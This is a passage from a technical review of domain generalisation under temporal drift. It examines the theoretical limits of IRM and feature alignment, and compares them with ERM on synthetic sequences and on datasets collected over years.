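When there is more than one unstable feature, it is not enough for each one to vary. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse this in a model of the same form as the one Xie and colleagues later used for evolving features. The label $y$ is again $1$ or $-1$, though not necessarily with equal probability. The invariant features $z_c$ have mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$. The evolving features are replaced by $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$, with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ differ between domains. The developer sees an input $x=f(z_c,z_e)$, where $f$ never maps two different sets of features to the same input. The developer has unlimited data from each of $E$ sources.

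When $f$ and the encoder are linear, and under mild conditions on the means and variances, the best predictor on $z_c$ alone is the solution of IRM if and only if $E>d_e$. With fewer sources, some encoder that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower source loss.

A case with two environmental features shows why. Let all variances be 1, and let the environmental means be $(1,2)$ in one source and $(2,1)$ in the other. Each feature alone has a different relation to the label in the two sources. But their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both, so its best classifier is the same in both. In general, a weighted sum $p\cdot z_e$ passes if

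$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{in every source } e,$$

for some constant $\tilde\mu$, because the best coefficient is twice the mean divided by the variance. Each source adds one equation for the $d_e$ weights in $p$. Up to $d_e$ sources usually leave a solution.

If the example also has one invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, that feature alone gives 84% accuracy. The sum of the environmental features gives 98%, so a predictor that uses no invariant feature beats the invariant predictor on both sources. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this happens whenever $\sigma_e\tilde\mu$ exceeds $\lVert\mu_c\rVert/\sigma_c$ and the classes are not too unbalanced. Here the two values are 2.12 and 1. In their simulations with unit variances, the environmental predictor kept its advantage until the number of sources reached roughly the number of environmental features minus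 the number of invariant ones.

IRM would achieve its best source accuracy, 99%, by combining the invariant feature with the sum. In a target with means $(-1,-2)$, that predictor's accuracy is only 7%. A third source at $(1,1)$ would have prevented this, because the sum has a mean of $2y$ there and needs a different coefficient.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold with three invariant and six environmental features. With six or fewer sources, IRM mostly performed like ERM and failed badly when they reversed the environmental correlations. With more than six, it came close to the ideal invariant predictor. Training collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty weight and learning rate carefully.

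The number of sources can be misleading under steady drift. Suppose the means move from $(1,2)$ to $(2,1)$, $(3,0)$ and $(4,-1)$. These points lie on one line, so the sum has mean $3y$ in every source, and adding more sources on the line would not rule it out. The conditions of the theorem exclude this case, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that such arrangements have probability zero if the parameters come from a continuous distribution. That is reassuring for an unordered collection of domains, but a constant drift produces exactly such an arrangement. Using the sum does no harm while the means stay on the line, but if the drift changes direction, the predictor can fail no matter how many sources it was trained on.

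### A predictor that is invariant only near the sources

With a nonlinear encoder, no number of sources gives a comparable guarantee. The construction behind the nonlinear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, discussed earlier, is easiest to follow when every $\sigma_e$ is 1. For a chosen number $a>1$, one ball of radius $\sqrt{a\,d_e}$ is centered on each source mean $\mu_e$ and another on its mirror image $-\mu_e$. The encoder returns only the invariant features inside these balls and all features outside them. The final classifier uses the coefficients that are best for ERM.

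Almost all source examples fall inside the balls. The share outside is at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min\{a-1,(a-1)^2\}/8\big),$$

and IRM's penalty is of order $p^2\big(c_a d_e+\overline{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\big)$, where $c_a$ depends only on $a$ and the last term is the average squared length of the source means. Both are negligible when $d_e$ is large. The same construction defeats V-REx, because the error rates of two sources can differ by at most $p$.

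A target is far from the sources if its environmental mean $\mu_T$ satisfies

$$\lVert\mu_T-\mu_e\rVert\ge(\sqrt a+s)\sqrt{d_e}\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert\mu_T+\mu_e\rVert\ge(\sqrt a+s)\sqrt{d_e}$$

for every source $e$ and some $s>0$. Each ball is then at least $s\sqrt{d_e}$ standard deviations from the target's mean. All the balls together contain at most a share

$$q=2E\,\Phi(-s\sqrt{d_e})$$

of the target, and on the rest the predictor is identical to ERM. (The paper states a looser value of $q$.)

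With three sources, 100 environmental features, $a=2$ and $s=0.3$, a typical source example lies 10 units from its own mean. The balls have a radius of 14.1, and fewer than four source examples in a million fall outside them. A target is far once its mean is 17.1 units from every source mean and every mirror image, a shift of 1.7 standard deviations in each feature. The predictor then behaves like ERM on more than 99% of the target.

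Behaving like ERM is not always bad. The error rate exceeds $97.5\%-q$ under two further assumptions. The first is that ERM's coefficients on the environmental features work reasonably well in every source, meaning that the average score they produce is at least $1-g$ times the average score from that source's own best coefficients, for some $g<1$. The second is that the target reverses the environmental correlations strongly enough, so that $\mu_T=-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$ with

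$$\sum_e\alpha_e\lVert\mu_e\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1-g}.$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the log-odds of the two classes and $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of ERM's score. An exact mirror image of a source falls inside the mirrored balls, where the predictor uses only invariant features and does well, so it does not count as far.

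Kamath and colleagues object that the sources in the example barely overlap, which lets the encoder memorise them. This objection and the earlier one, that training may not find this predictor, are both fair reasons not to treat the result as a forecast. But the result does show that a small invariance penalty on the sources is not sufficient evidence of invariance elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that sources covering the whole space of possible domains would remove the problem, but that ERM would then probably perform just as well.

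### Several invariant predictors

Even an invariance that holds in every future domain may not be the one to use. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of domains with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which takes the values $-1$, $0$ and $1$. In every domain,

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X_1]=0.3\,X_1,\qquad \mathbb E[Y\mid X_2]=0.3\,X_2.$$

Both features therefore support an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor can use the two together, because their joint relation to the label changes. The domains differ in a parameter $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$, and $X_2$ is zero with probability $1/3+2\theta$. The expected losses (half the squared error) are

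$$0.47\ \text{ for } X_1,\qquad 0.47+0.09\,\theta\ \text{ for } X_2.$$

If $\theta$ is negative in all sources, IRM selects $X_2$. As $\theta$ rises towards $1/3$, $X_2$ becomes zero almost always, and the loss approaches 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero. The feature rarely occurs, although its relation to the label stays the same. Similarly, a hairstyle might go out of fashion but still indicate the same sex on the few people who wear it.

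If we also required the feature's own distribution to be invariant, we would select $X_1$. But this stricter rule, like feature alignment, fails when the share of girls changes.

The practical version of IRM has another problem, because its gradient condition admits predictors that are not invariant in the original sense. Kamath and colleagues show this with two binary features like $A$ and $B$. The stable feature matches the label 90% of the time, while the other matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the sources and 10% in the target.

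| Predictor | Loss on first source | Loss on second source | Loss on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradient condition | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The gradient condition relies more on the unstable feature than ERM does. Adding more sources in which that feature is right more than 72% of the time changes nothing. All three predictors choose the class that the stable feature indicates, so their accuracy is 90% everywhere and only their confidence is worse. Solving the equations for squared loss, and for predictors that change sign when both inputs do, shows that the extra solutions exist only if the stable feature is right more than about 85% of the time, so the gradient condition still finds the right answer when $A$ is right 75% of the time.

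### When an invariance extends along a path

Domains ordered in time follow a path through the space of distributions. Kamath and colleagues show that continuity of this path is not enough to infer later invariance from earlier domains. They construct a continuous path on which even infinitely many sources, filling the whole first quarter, do not determine which predictors are invariant later. The tie is such a case if its agreement with the label stays at exactly 90% for a while and then begins to fall.

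A relation cannot stay fixed for a while and then break if the path is analytic, meaning that a power series describes every probability near each point on the path. This is because an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. With finitely many inputs and labels, almost any two sources on such a path determine all the invariant predictors. The exceptions are coincidences, such as a curve that passes through 90% in three source periods and then through 60% and 30%.

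This result is the most favourable one for invariance under drift, but it assumes exact knowledge of the source distributions. Let the agreement of the tie in period $t$ be

$$0.3+\frac{0.6}{1+e^{5(t-4)}}.$$

This path is analytic. Its values are 90.0%, 90.0% and 89.6% in the three source periods, then 60% and 30%. In principle, the small drop in the third period reveals the change, but a standard test at the 5% level would need about 90,000 labelled portraits per period to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

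### How many domains suffice

Another approach drops invariance and treats domains as random samples. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) assume that the sources are independent draws from one population of domains and that targets come from the same population. Their only other assumption about how the domains are related is that some predictor in the chosen class has an acceptable error on all of them.

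The answer depends on the domain shattering dimension, $D$, which is defined for an acceptable error rate $\tau$ and a margin $m$. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below $\tau-m$ on every domain in the first group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the second. $D$ is the size of the largest shattered set. If $D$ is large, predictors can do well on almost any selection of domains while failing on the others, so success on the sources is weak evidence of success on other domains.

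The learning rule is to choose the predictor whose worst error on any source is lowest. With $n$ sources and probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the population on which this predictor's error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

No method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in general, although the proof of the lower bound adds a few domains to the family and uses a slightly stricter error rate. $D$ is at most of order $V\log(1/m)$, where $V$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Any class that can be learned from a finite sample in one domain can therefore be learned from finitely many domains.

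Pooling the data does not provide this guarantee. Dwork and colleagues compare a predictor with 30% error on every domain to one with 0% error on half the domains and 50% on the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

The tie example shows how much depends on random sampling. If the only two predictors are "follow $A$" and "follow $B$", and $\tau$ is 30% with a margin of 4 points, then $D=1$. This is the easiest kind of problem, since a single source in which $B$ does badly is enough to reject it. If $B$ does badly in 10% of all periods, thirty periods drawn at random will include none of the bad ones with probability $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, but thirty consecutive periods from before the dress code changes are certain to include none. The rule then chooses $B$, because its worst source error is 10%, compared with 25% for $A$.

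Domains ordered in time violate the assumption of independent draws from one population in two ways. Neighbouring periods resemble each other, so thirty years of portraits under one dress code may provide little more information than one independent domain. The targets also all come later than the sources, so they are not draws from the same population unless the process has no lasting trend. Dwork and colleagues are motivated by medicine, where models developed at well-funded research hospitals have to work in remote communities. The assumption is doubtful there too, because leading hospitals are not a random sample of all hospitals.

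### Repairs to IRM and what they require

IRM provably succeeds in some settings where ERM fails. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods by the cause of the shift. Under covariate drift, both approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. But if a feature is an effect of the label, like the tie, or if a hidden factor influences both the feature and the label, ERM keeps using that feature even with unlimited data, whereas IRM comes arbitrarily close to the predictor that ignores it.

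The guarantee for IRM covers linear and polynomial relations. It requires that a linear map can recover the causal features from the inputs, and that the sources differ in enough directions. For a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs, the number of sources has to grow like $n^p$. A cubic relation in ten inputs would need on the order of a thousand sources, and few archives of yearly data could contain that many.

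*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proposes an algorithm that applies feature alignment in repeated rounds and needs far fewer sources. In a variant of the model above, the paper proves that the algorithm generalises with high probability after a number of sources proportional to the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions. ERM and IRM need a number proportional to the number of spurious dimensions. For 1,000 spurious dimensions, the natural logarithm is about 7. The result also gives distribution matching a justification it had lacked, but it does not cover a sequence whose means stay on one line, or a feature that has not varied at all.

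Another repair adds an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much information the features carry. As *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) explains, the encoder then keeps only as much of the input as it needs to predict the label, which encourages it to drop spurious features. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that this overcomes some failures of both ERM and IRM in linear classification when the invariant features contain all the information about the label, making the spurious ones redundant. The paper also shows that generalisation is impossible unless the range of the invariant features in the targets overlaps with their range in the sources, a condition that drift can violate.

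For the portraits, the bottleneck would keep the wrong feature. $A$ and $B$ each take one bit to store, but in the sources $B$ carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and $A$ only 0.19, so an encoder with room for one keeps $B$, the tie. The theorem does not apply here because the invariant feature does not contain all the information about the label.

Finding the invariant direction may also be computationally hard. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds it from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can do the same if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. In their synthetic tests, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. These are worst cases, and they list several kinds of structure that make the search easy, such as an invariant direction that involves only a few inputs.

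All of these repairs need sources in which the unstable relation varies, so the most direct remedy is to look for such a source. If the archive contained an older period in which the tie was right only 70% of the time, exact IRM would reject the tie and settle on $A$. An older source did not help in the Gaussian example of the distance to the source mixture, because it extended the hull in the wrong direction. But a source can help to identify an invariance without being any closer to the target. Portraits from a few schools with a different dress code would help the developer more than another thousand under the same dress code.

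## Tests with controlled drift

The evidence for the three failures described so far comes mostly from theorems and constructed examples. In *Non-stationary Domain Generalization*, Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2024) argue that fixed invariance often fails on evolving domains because the targets drift away from the source mixture, and they test this underlying claim directly.

### Five rotations of handwritten digits

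The most direct test used images of handwritten digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° or 60°, with each angle as a domain. DANN was trained on four of the angles and tested on the fifth, for each angle in turn. The 0° and 60° targets counted as drift because they lie beyond the range of the sources, and the three inner angles counted as conventional domain generalisation. DANN averaged 52.6% on the two end angles and 66.1% on the inner ones.

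The claim predicts this 13.5-point gap, but the gap could also have a cause unrelated to alignment. An end angle has sources on only one side, so it should be harder for any method, and Pham and colleagues give no ERM score for the same split. The inner angles are not mixtures of their neighbours either, so all five targets lie outside the convex hull of the sources. The test therefore compares interpolation in angle with extrapolation in angle.

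The scores are also uneven. The target angles 15° and 45° each have sources 15°, 15°, 30° and 45° away, yet DANN scored 59.1% on one and 69.2% on the other, a difference nearly as large as the effect itself. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between training runs for this test.

DomainBed, the benchmark suite of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, provides the missing control because it includes DANN scores to compare with the ERM scores given earlier for six rotations.

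| Target angle | DANN, five-angle test | DANN, DomainBed | ERM, DomainBed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 51.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 15° | 59.1% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 30° | 70.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 45° | 69.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 60° | 53.9% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 75° | not included | 95.9% | 96.7% |

In DomainBed, ERM loses 2.9 points at the end angles and DANN loses 3.2, a difference of about one standard error. The 60° angle is an end angle in the first test and an inner angle in the second, where DANN performs well on it, so the difficulty comes from an angle's position in the range. CORAL also performs much like ERM. *Moment Alignment* reports newer DomainBed scores in which CORAL is 0.4 points better than ERM at both ends.

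This control has a weakness, because 99% accuracy leaves little room for methods to differ. DomainBed divides the whole digit collection among its six angles, which gives each more than 11,000 images. The version in most earlier work had only 1,000 digits, and accuracy dropped more at the end angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list nine earlier methods, and all nine did worse at 0° and 75° than at 15°, 30° and 60°. A sizeable gap can appear even without feature alignment. CrossGrad, one of the nine, augments the data instead, and it scored 88.3% and 91.4% at the end angles and about 98% in between.

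DANN is more sensitive than ERM to its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz normally chose settings by accuracy on held-out source images. When they instead chose them by leaving out one source at a time, ERM's scores hardly changed, but DANN's fell to 85.5% at 0° and 78.1% at 15°. The standard error at 15° was 16.5 points over three runs, which suggests that one run largely failed. Since 15° is an inner angle, unstable training can produce low DANN scores even when the target lies within the range of the sources.

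### Longer sequences

Pham and colleagues also tested longer sequences, this time with ERM alongside the invariance methods. Circle has 30 domains spaced along a semicircle. The inputs in domain $t$ are points in the plane, drawn from a round Gaussian with mean

$$(r\cos 6t^\circ,\; r\sin 6t^\circ),$$

and the label is whether a point lies inside the circle of radius $r$ on which these means sit. Each domain is the previous one rotated by 6°. The labelling rule never changes, so this is pure covariate drift. A perfect invariant feature also exists, because a point's distance from the centre determines its label and has the same distribution in every domain.

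Circle can therefore show the first failure, in which an encoder aligned on the sources is no longer aligned on the target. It can show the second, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, only if the encoder discards part of the input. The third failure, in which a source regularity later breaks, appears in a mild form. The domains start at the right-hand end of the arc, where the inside of the circle is to the left, so points further left are more likely to be inside. This link weakens as the domains move up the arc, disappears at 90° and then reverses. Unlike the tie in the school portraits, the link already varies between the sources, so there is some warning before it breaks.

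In Circle-Hard the steps grow by one degree each time, so domain $t$ sits at $t(t-1)/2$ degrees. The first ten domains cover 45° and the next ten cover another 145°. The paper's dataset table lists 30 domains, but its formulas and plots imply 20. Circle-Hard can show the same failures as Circle, with targets that drift faster than the sources did.

The third sequence consists of handwritten digits in 30 rotations, 6° apart, with 1,000 images each. For most digits this is also covariate drift, so the sequence can show the first failure. The second failure also appears late in the sequence, because a 6 rotated by 174° looks much like an upright 9. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether any truly rotation-invariant features can distinguish the digits. The sequence has no planted shortcut that holds in the sources and then breaks, so it cannot isolate the third failure.

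The main protocol keeps the targets fairly close to the sources. For a sequence of 30 domains, Pham and colleagues first train on domains 1 to 15 and test on the next five. They then add one domain to the sources and repeat, until the sources are domains 1 to 25. The reported accuracy is the average of all 55 results. No target lies more than five steps beyond the newest source, which is at most 30° on Circle and the rotated digits.

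### Fixed invariance compared with ERM

The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs and the standard deviation between runs. G2DM is the method of Albuquerque and colleagues.

| Method | Circle | Circle-Hard | 30 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.6 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 1.7 | 56.6 ± 1.8 |
| DANN | 88.8 ± 1.2 | 65.1 ± 0.9 | 58.3 ± 1.2 |
| CDANN | 89.8 ± 0.1 | 64.1 ± 1.3 | 58.2 ± 0.9 |
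| CORAL | 90.1 ± 0.5 | 66.1 ± 1.5 | 51.4 ± 2.6 |
| G2DM | 89.4 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 2.7 | 57.6 ± 0.4 |
| IRM | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 62.4 ± 2.7 | 27.0 ± 1.1 |

The four alignment methods beat ERM in six of the twelve comparisons and lose to it in the other six. The largest gain is 1.6 points and the largest loss is 5.2, both on the rotations. Alignment looks slightly better on the worst block of five targets, where it beats ERM in eight of the twelve comparisons. On the rotations, DANN does a little better than ERM even though every target lies beyond the end of the source range. The paper gives no ERM score for the five-angle test, and this comparison is the closest substitute. It provides no evidence that alignment caused the drop at the end angles.

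IRM is worse than ERM on all three sequences, and it classifies barely a quarter of the rotated digits correctly. Drift may not be the cause. In DomainBed, IRM averaged 97.9% on rotated digits, about the same as ERM. Pham and colleagues compare source and target accuracy only for ERM, so IRM may already have failed on the source domains. That would be consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' finding that IRM needs careful tuning.

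Training on the newest domain alone gave 76.6% on Circle, 58.1% on Circle-Hard and 37.5% on the rotations, far below ERM in each case. Older domains can therefore help even if they don't bring the source mixture closer to the target, although part of the benefit must come from having more data. Training on all the domains in chronological order, with no alignment, gave 60.7% on the rotations, better than any of the fixed-invariance methods. On Circle and Circle-Hard, however, it did worse than ERM.

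The paper also uses two real datasets, Yearbook (American school portraits) and CLEAR (photographs of ten kinds of object). They mix several kinds of change, so they cannot separate the three failures, but the pattern is similar. Only CORAL beat ERM, and only on CLEAR, by 1.9 points. IRM trailed ERM by 6.1 points on one dataset and 19.5 on the other.

### More distant targets

If fixed invariance depends on targets staying near the sources, any advantage it has should shrink as targets move farther away. An average over nearby targets can hide that decline. Qin, Wang and Li (2022), in *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, left a gap between sources and targets. On their version of Circle, they trained on domains 1 to 15, chose settings on domains 16 to 20, and tested on domains 21 to 30. ERM averaged 49.9%, IRM 51.3% and CORAL 53.9%.

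CORAL's advantage came entirely from the nearer half of the targets, where it averaged 61.2% and ERM 53.0%. On the five farthest targets, ERM, IRM and CORAL had identical scores in every domain, averaging 46.7%, as happens when all three put every point in the same class. The shape of the problem suggests that the models learned from the right-hand side of the arc that "further left" means "inside", and so labeled everything on the far left as inside.

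The rotated digits show the same pattern. Qin and colleagues used 19 rotations up to 180° and tested on the last six. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* reports scores for each target separately. Its averages match theirs, so the scores probably come from the same runs.

| Target, in order of rotation | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.8% | 58.8% | 47.7% |
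| Second | 44.2% | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Third | 37.8% | 38.9% | 34.1% |
| Fourth | 38.3% | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| Fifth | 40.9% | 41.3% | 37.8% |
| Sixth | 43.6% | 43.5% | 40.3% |

CORAL beats ERM by two points on the first two targets and ties with it on the last. Accuracy recovers towards 180°, probably because digits such as 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down. A larger rotation therefore does not always move the target further from the sources in ways that affect accuracy. The comparison with Pham and colleagues also shows that a single score is weak evidence. On rotations, CORAL scored 5.2 points below ERM in their runs but 0.9 above it here, while IRM scored 29.7 points below ERM in their runs and 4.6 below it here.

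On a third sequence, Sine, alignment was clearly harmful. The label depends on whether a point lies below a sine curve, and the sources cover the left part of the curve. ERM averaged 63.0%, IRM 63.2% and CORAL 51.6%. For the second target, *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025) reports 91.0% for ERM but only 57.1% for CORAL. A likely reason is that a classifier needs a point's horizontal position to determine the curve's height there, but that position also reveals the domain. Alignment pushes the encoder to discard it, whereas IRM allows feature distributions to differ. On Circle, by contrast, the position along the arc is irrelevant once the distance from the centre is known. Because Sine has a fixed labelling rule, it can show only the first failure and the loss of useful information through alignment.

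### Changes in the labelling rule

Qin and colleagues also made versions of Circle and Sine in which the labelling rule itself changes. In Circle-C the circle's centre moves gradually, so a point that was inside in one domain may be outside in a later one. Circle-C can show the second failure but can't isolate it, because the inputs move as well. ERM scored 34.0%, CORAL 34.1% and IRM 38.5%, all below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

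Sine-C swaps the two labels from the sixth domain onwards. Seven of the source domains already follow the new rule, so the dataset cannot be used to test what happens when a regularity breaks only after training. ERM scored 61.5%, almost as high as without the swap, and IRM scored 61.2%. The inputs move over time, so a flexible model can probably use a point's position to determine which rule applies.

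Colored MNIST is a better test of the third failure because the link between colour and label reverses in the target. It has two sources and a distant target instead of a steady sequence. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using source data, all nine algorithms scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on that target. When they used target data instead, IRM reached 65.2%, CDANN 40.5%, ERM 30.0% and DANN 29.3%.

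The order of these scores makes sense because each colour is about equally common in both sources, so matching overall distributions does little to make DANN drop colour. The link between colour and label does differ between the sources, and CDANN and IRM can detect that. MMD also matches overall distributions but reached 50.2%, perhaps because it picked up the differing combinations of shape and colour. Fixed invariance can therefore help a great deal when an unstable feature varies between the sources, but here the developer needed target data to find the settings that made it work. None of these datasets contains a shortcut as constant as the tie.

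### The cost of the alignment penalty

Comparing DANN or CORAL with ERM varies several things at once, including training settings and stability. Pham and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the penalty in an ablation on Circle-Hard, where they removed the parts of their own method, AIRL, in turn. AIRL lets both the representation and the classifier change along the sequence of domains, and penalises differences in within-class feature covariance between consecutive domains.

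| Representation | Alignment penalty | Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst block of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Yes | Adaptive | 73.5% | 63.3% |
| Adaptive | Yes | Fixed | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| Fixed | No | Adaptive | 68.3% | 60.2% |
| Fixed | Yes | Adaptive | 65.5% | 58.7% |

The last two rows matter most. With a fixed representation, aligning each domain with the next aligns all of them, because if the first domain's covariances equal the second's, and the second's equal the third's, all three are equal. The penalty therefore enforces fixed invariance, at least for covariances, and removing it raises accuracy by 2.8 points.

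Pham and colleagues don't report how much the ablation results varied between runs. If each variant's results varied as much as the full method's did on this dataset (2.2 points), and they used five runs as elsewhere, the difference would be about two standard errors. The main results offer some support. CDANN, which also aligns features within each class, was 2.9 points below ERM on Circle-Hard, or about three standard errors. But CORAL was only 0.8 points below, and G2DM was 0.8 above.

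Nguyen and colleagues do report the variation in their similar comparison on PACS. Class alignment across all sources lowered accuracy by two points, and the variation was at most 0.3 points. Aligning a random selection of the class and domain pairs lowered accuracy just as much. This comparison measures the loss from alignment without drift.

In the ablation on Circle-Hard, making the representation adaptive raised accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% with the penalty in place. The ablation does not include an adaptive representation without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on aligning consecutive domains and how much the adaptive representation would achieve alone.

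## Tests on data collected over years

Unlike controlled sequences, where the drift is designed, data collected over years drift on their own, usually in several ways at once. They can help test three claims that are easy to confuse: that accuracy falls on later data, that fixed invariance fails to prevent the fall, and that fixed invariance causes it. Telling these apart requires measuring how far each method's accuracy falls between held-out data from the training years and data from later years. ERM's results are enough to test the first claim. An invariant method fails to prevent the fall if its accuracy falls about as much as ERM's, and it makes the fall worse only if its accuracy falls more when everything else about the training is the same.

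### Accuracy on later years

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of natural drift over time in several fields. Earlier datasets of this kind had mostly covered a single field each. The benchmark has five datasets and six tasks, and models are trained on data from earlier years and tested on data from later ones.

| Task | Training years | Test years | ERM, training years | ERM, test years |
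|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy or girl in American school portraits (Yearbook) | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| News category from a headline | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% |
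| Subject category of an arXiv preprint from its title | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The years for the satellite images come from the benchmark's image counts, because its text gives several versions of them. AUROC is the percent chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 50 is no better than guessing. The drops range from 4.0 to 18.5 points and average 11.5.

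For each task, Yao and colleagues ran ERM on a range of split dates and kept the one with the largest performance gap. They also left out a weather dataset on which training without the later months reduced accuracy only slightly. The benchmark therefore shows that large falls in performance occur, but not how common they are.

Scores could also fall in later years because the later data is harder. To check this, they also trained ERM on data from all years and tested it on the later ones. The score rose from 72.9 to 91.0 for deaths in hospital and from 45.9% to 52.1% for preprints, both close to the scores for the training years. But by the paper's description, the test set includes examples that this version had trained on, which would inflate its scores. For readmission, adding the later years lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%, so the fall between the training years and later years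 on that task may have little to do with drift.

Accuracy doesn't always decline steadily, either. On Yearbook, models did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, even though the later portraits are further from the training years. The number of years since the training period is therefore at best a rough guide to how far the data has drifted from the source mixture.

Both hospital tasks use MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at one Boston hospital. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) used the same database for four predictions, each made four hours after a patient entered intensive care: death within a week, a long stay, sepsis, and the need for a ventilator. The study trained a model with ERM on patients from 2008–2010 and compared it, on each later period, with a model trained on that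 period. The loss was largest for sepsis in 2017–2019, at 9.0 points of AUROC. It was also clear for long stays but smaller for deaths. In Yao and colleagues' results, predictions of death had one of the largest falls, so the size of a fall depends on the inputs and the model as well as on the hospital. Yao and colleagues' model received only diagnosis and treatment codes, while Guo and colleagues also used laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements.

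Guo and colleagues illustrated the loss with 100 patients, of whom 11 develop sepsis. The 2008–2010 model would miss 4 of the 11 and raise 25 false alarms on patients from its own period, but would miss 5 and raise 32 on patients from 2017–2019. Another sepsis model, widely used in hospitals, was built on data from 2013–2015. According to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, it performed below expectation on 2018–2019 data from Michigan Medicine and produced many spurious alerts. The change of hospital may have contributed as much to this as the change of date.

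The largest falls are in malware detection, where malware authors have a reason to change their programs. *FARM* (2026), a study of Windows malware, distinguishes new malware families from changes within existing ones. It calls the latter covariate drift, but by this report's definition they could also be concept drift. If malware authors adopt a programming technique that used to indicate harmless software, the same features point to a different label.

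For *LAMDA* (2025), Haque, Hossain and colleagues collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They described each app by features such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. The detector that did best on the training period was trained on data from 2013 and 2014, except for the last month of each year, which they kept for testing.

| Test period | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
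|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013–2014 | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

F1 combines the share of malware that the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 also falls when malware becomes rarer in the test data, as it did in several of these years, but the share of malware missed doesn't depend on how rare malware is. The detector raised fewer false alarms than before but missed most of the new malware. On an older collection of Android apps, the same kind of detector's F1 fell only from 86.0 to 68.2, so the size of the fall again varies with the dataset.

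### Time windows as domains

CORAL and IRM need separate domains, but dated records form a continuous stream, so Yao and colleagues divided it with a sliding window. A window of $L$ years that moves one year at a time over $T$ years gives $T-L+1$ overlapping domains. With five-year windows, the first two domains of Yearbook would be 1930–1934 and 1931–1935.

Overlap makes neighbouring domains alike. If $P_t$ is the distribution in year $t$ and all years have equally many examples, neighbouring windows differ by

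$$W_{t+1}-W_t=\frac{P_{t+L}-P_t}{L}.$$

With five-year windows, the probability of any event can differ by at most 20 percentage points between neighbouring windows, however much the individual years differ. This reduces the variation that IRM needs to rule out an unstable feature. Each window is also a mixture of years, so the hull of the windows lies inside the hull of the single years, and using windows cannot bring the target closer to the source mixture.

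When Yao and colleagues removed the overlap between windows, IRM's score rose from 45.0% to 49.7% on the satellite images and from 35.8% to 38.9% on the preprints, but fell on the other four tasks. Removing the overlap also left fewer windows, which may explain why sharper differences between domains did not always help.

### Invariant methods on the same tasks

The table gives the scores on the test years, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

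| Task | ERM | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 79.5 ± 6.2 | 77.5 ± 2.2 | 80.5 ± 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 54.1 ± 0.3 | 49.4 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 1.2 |
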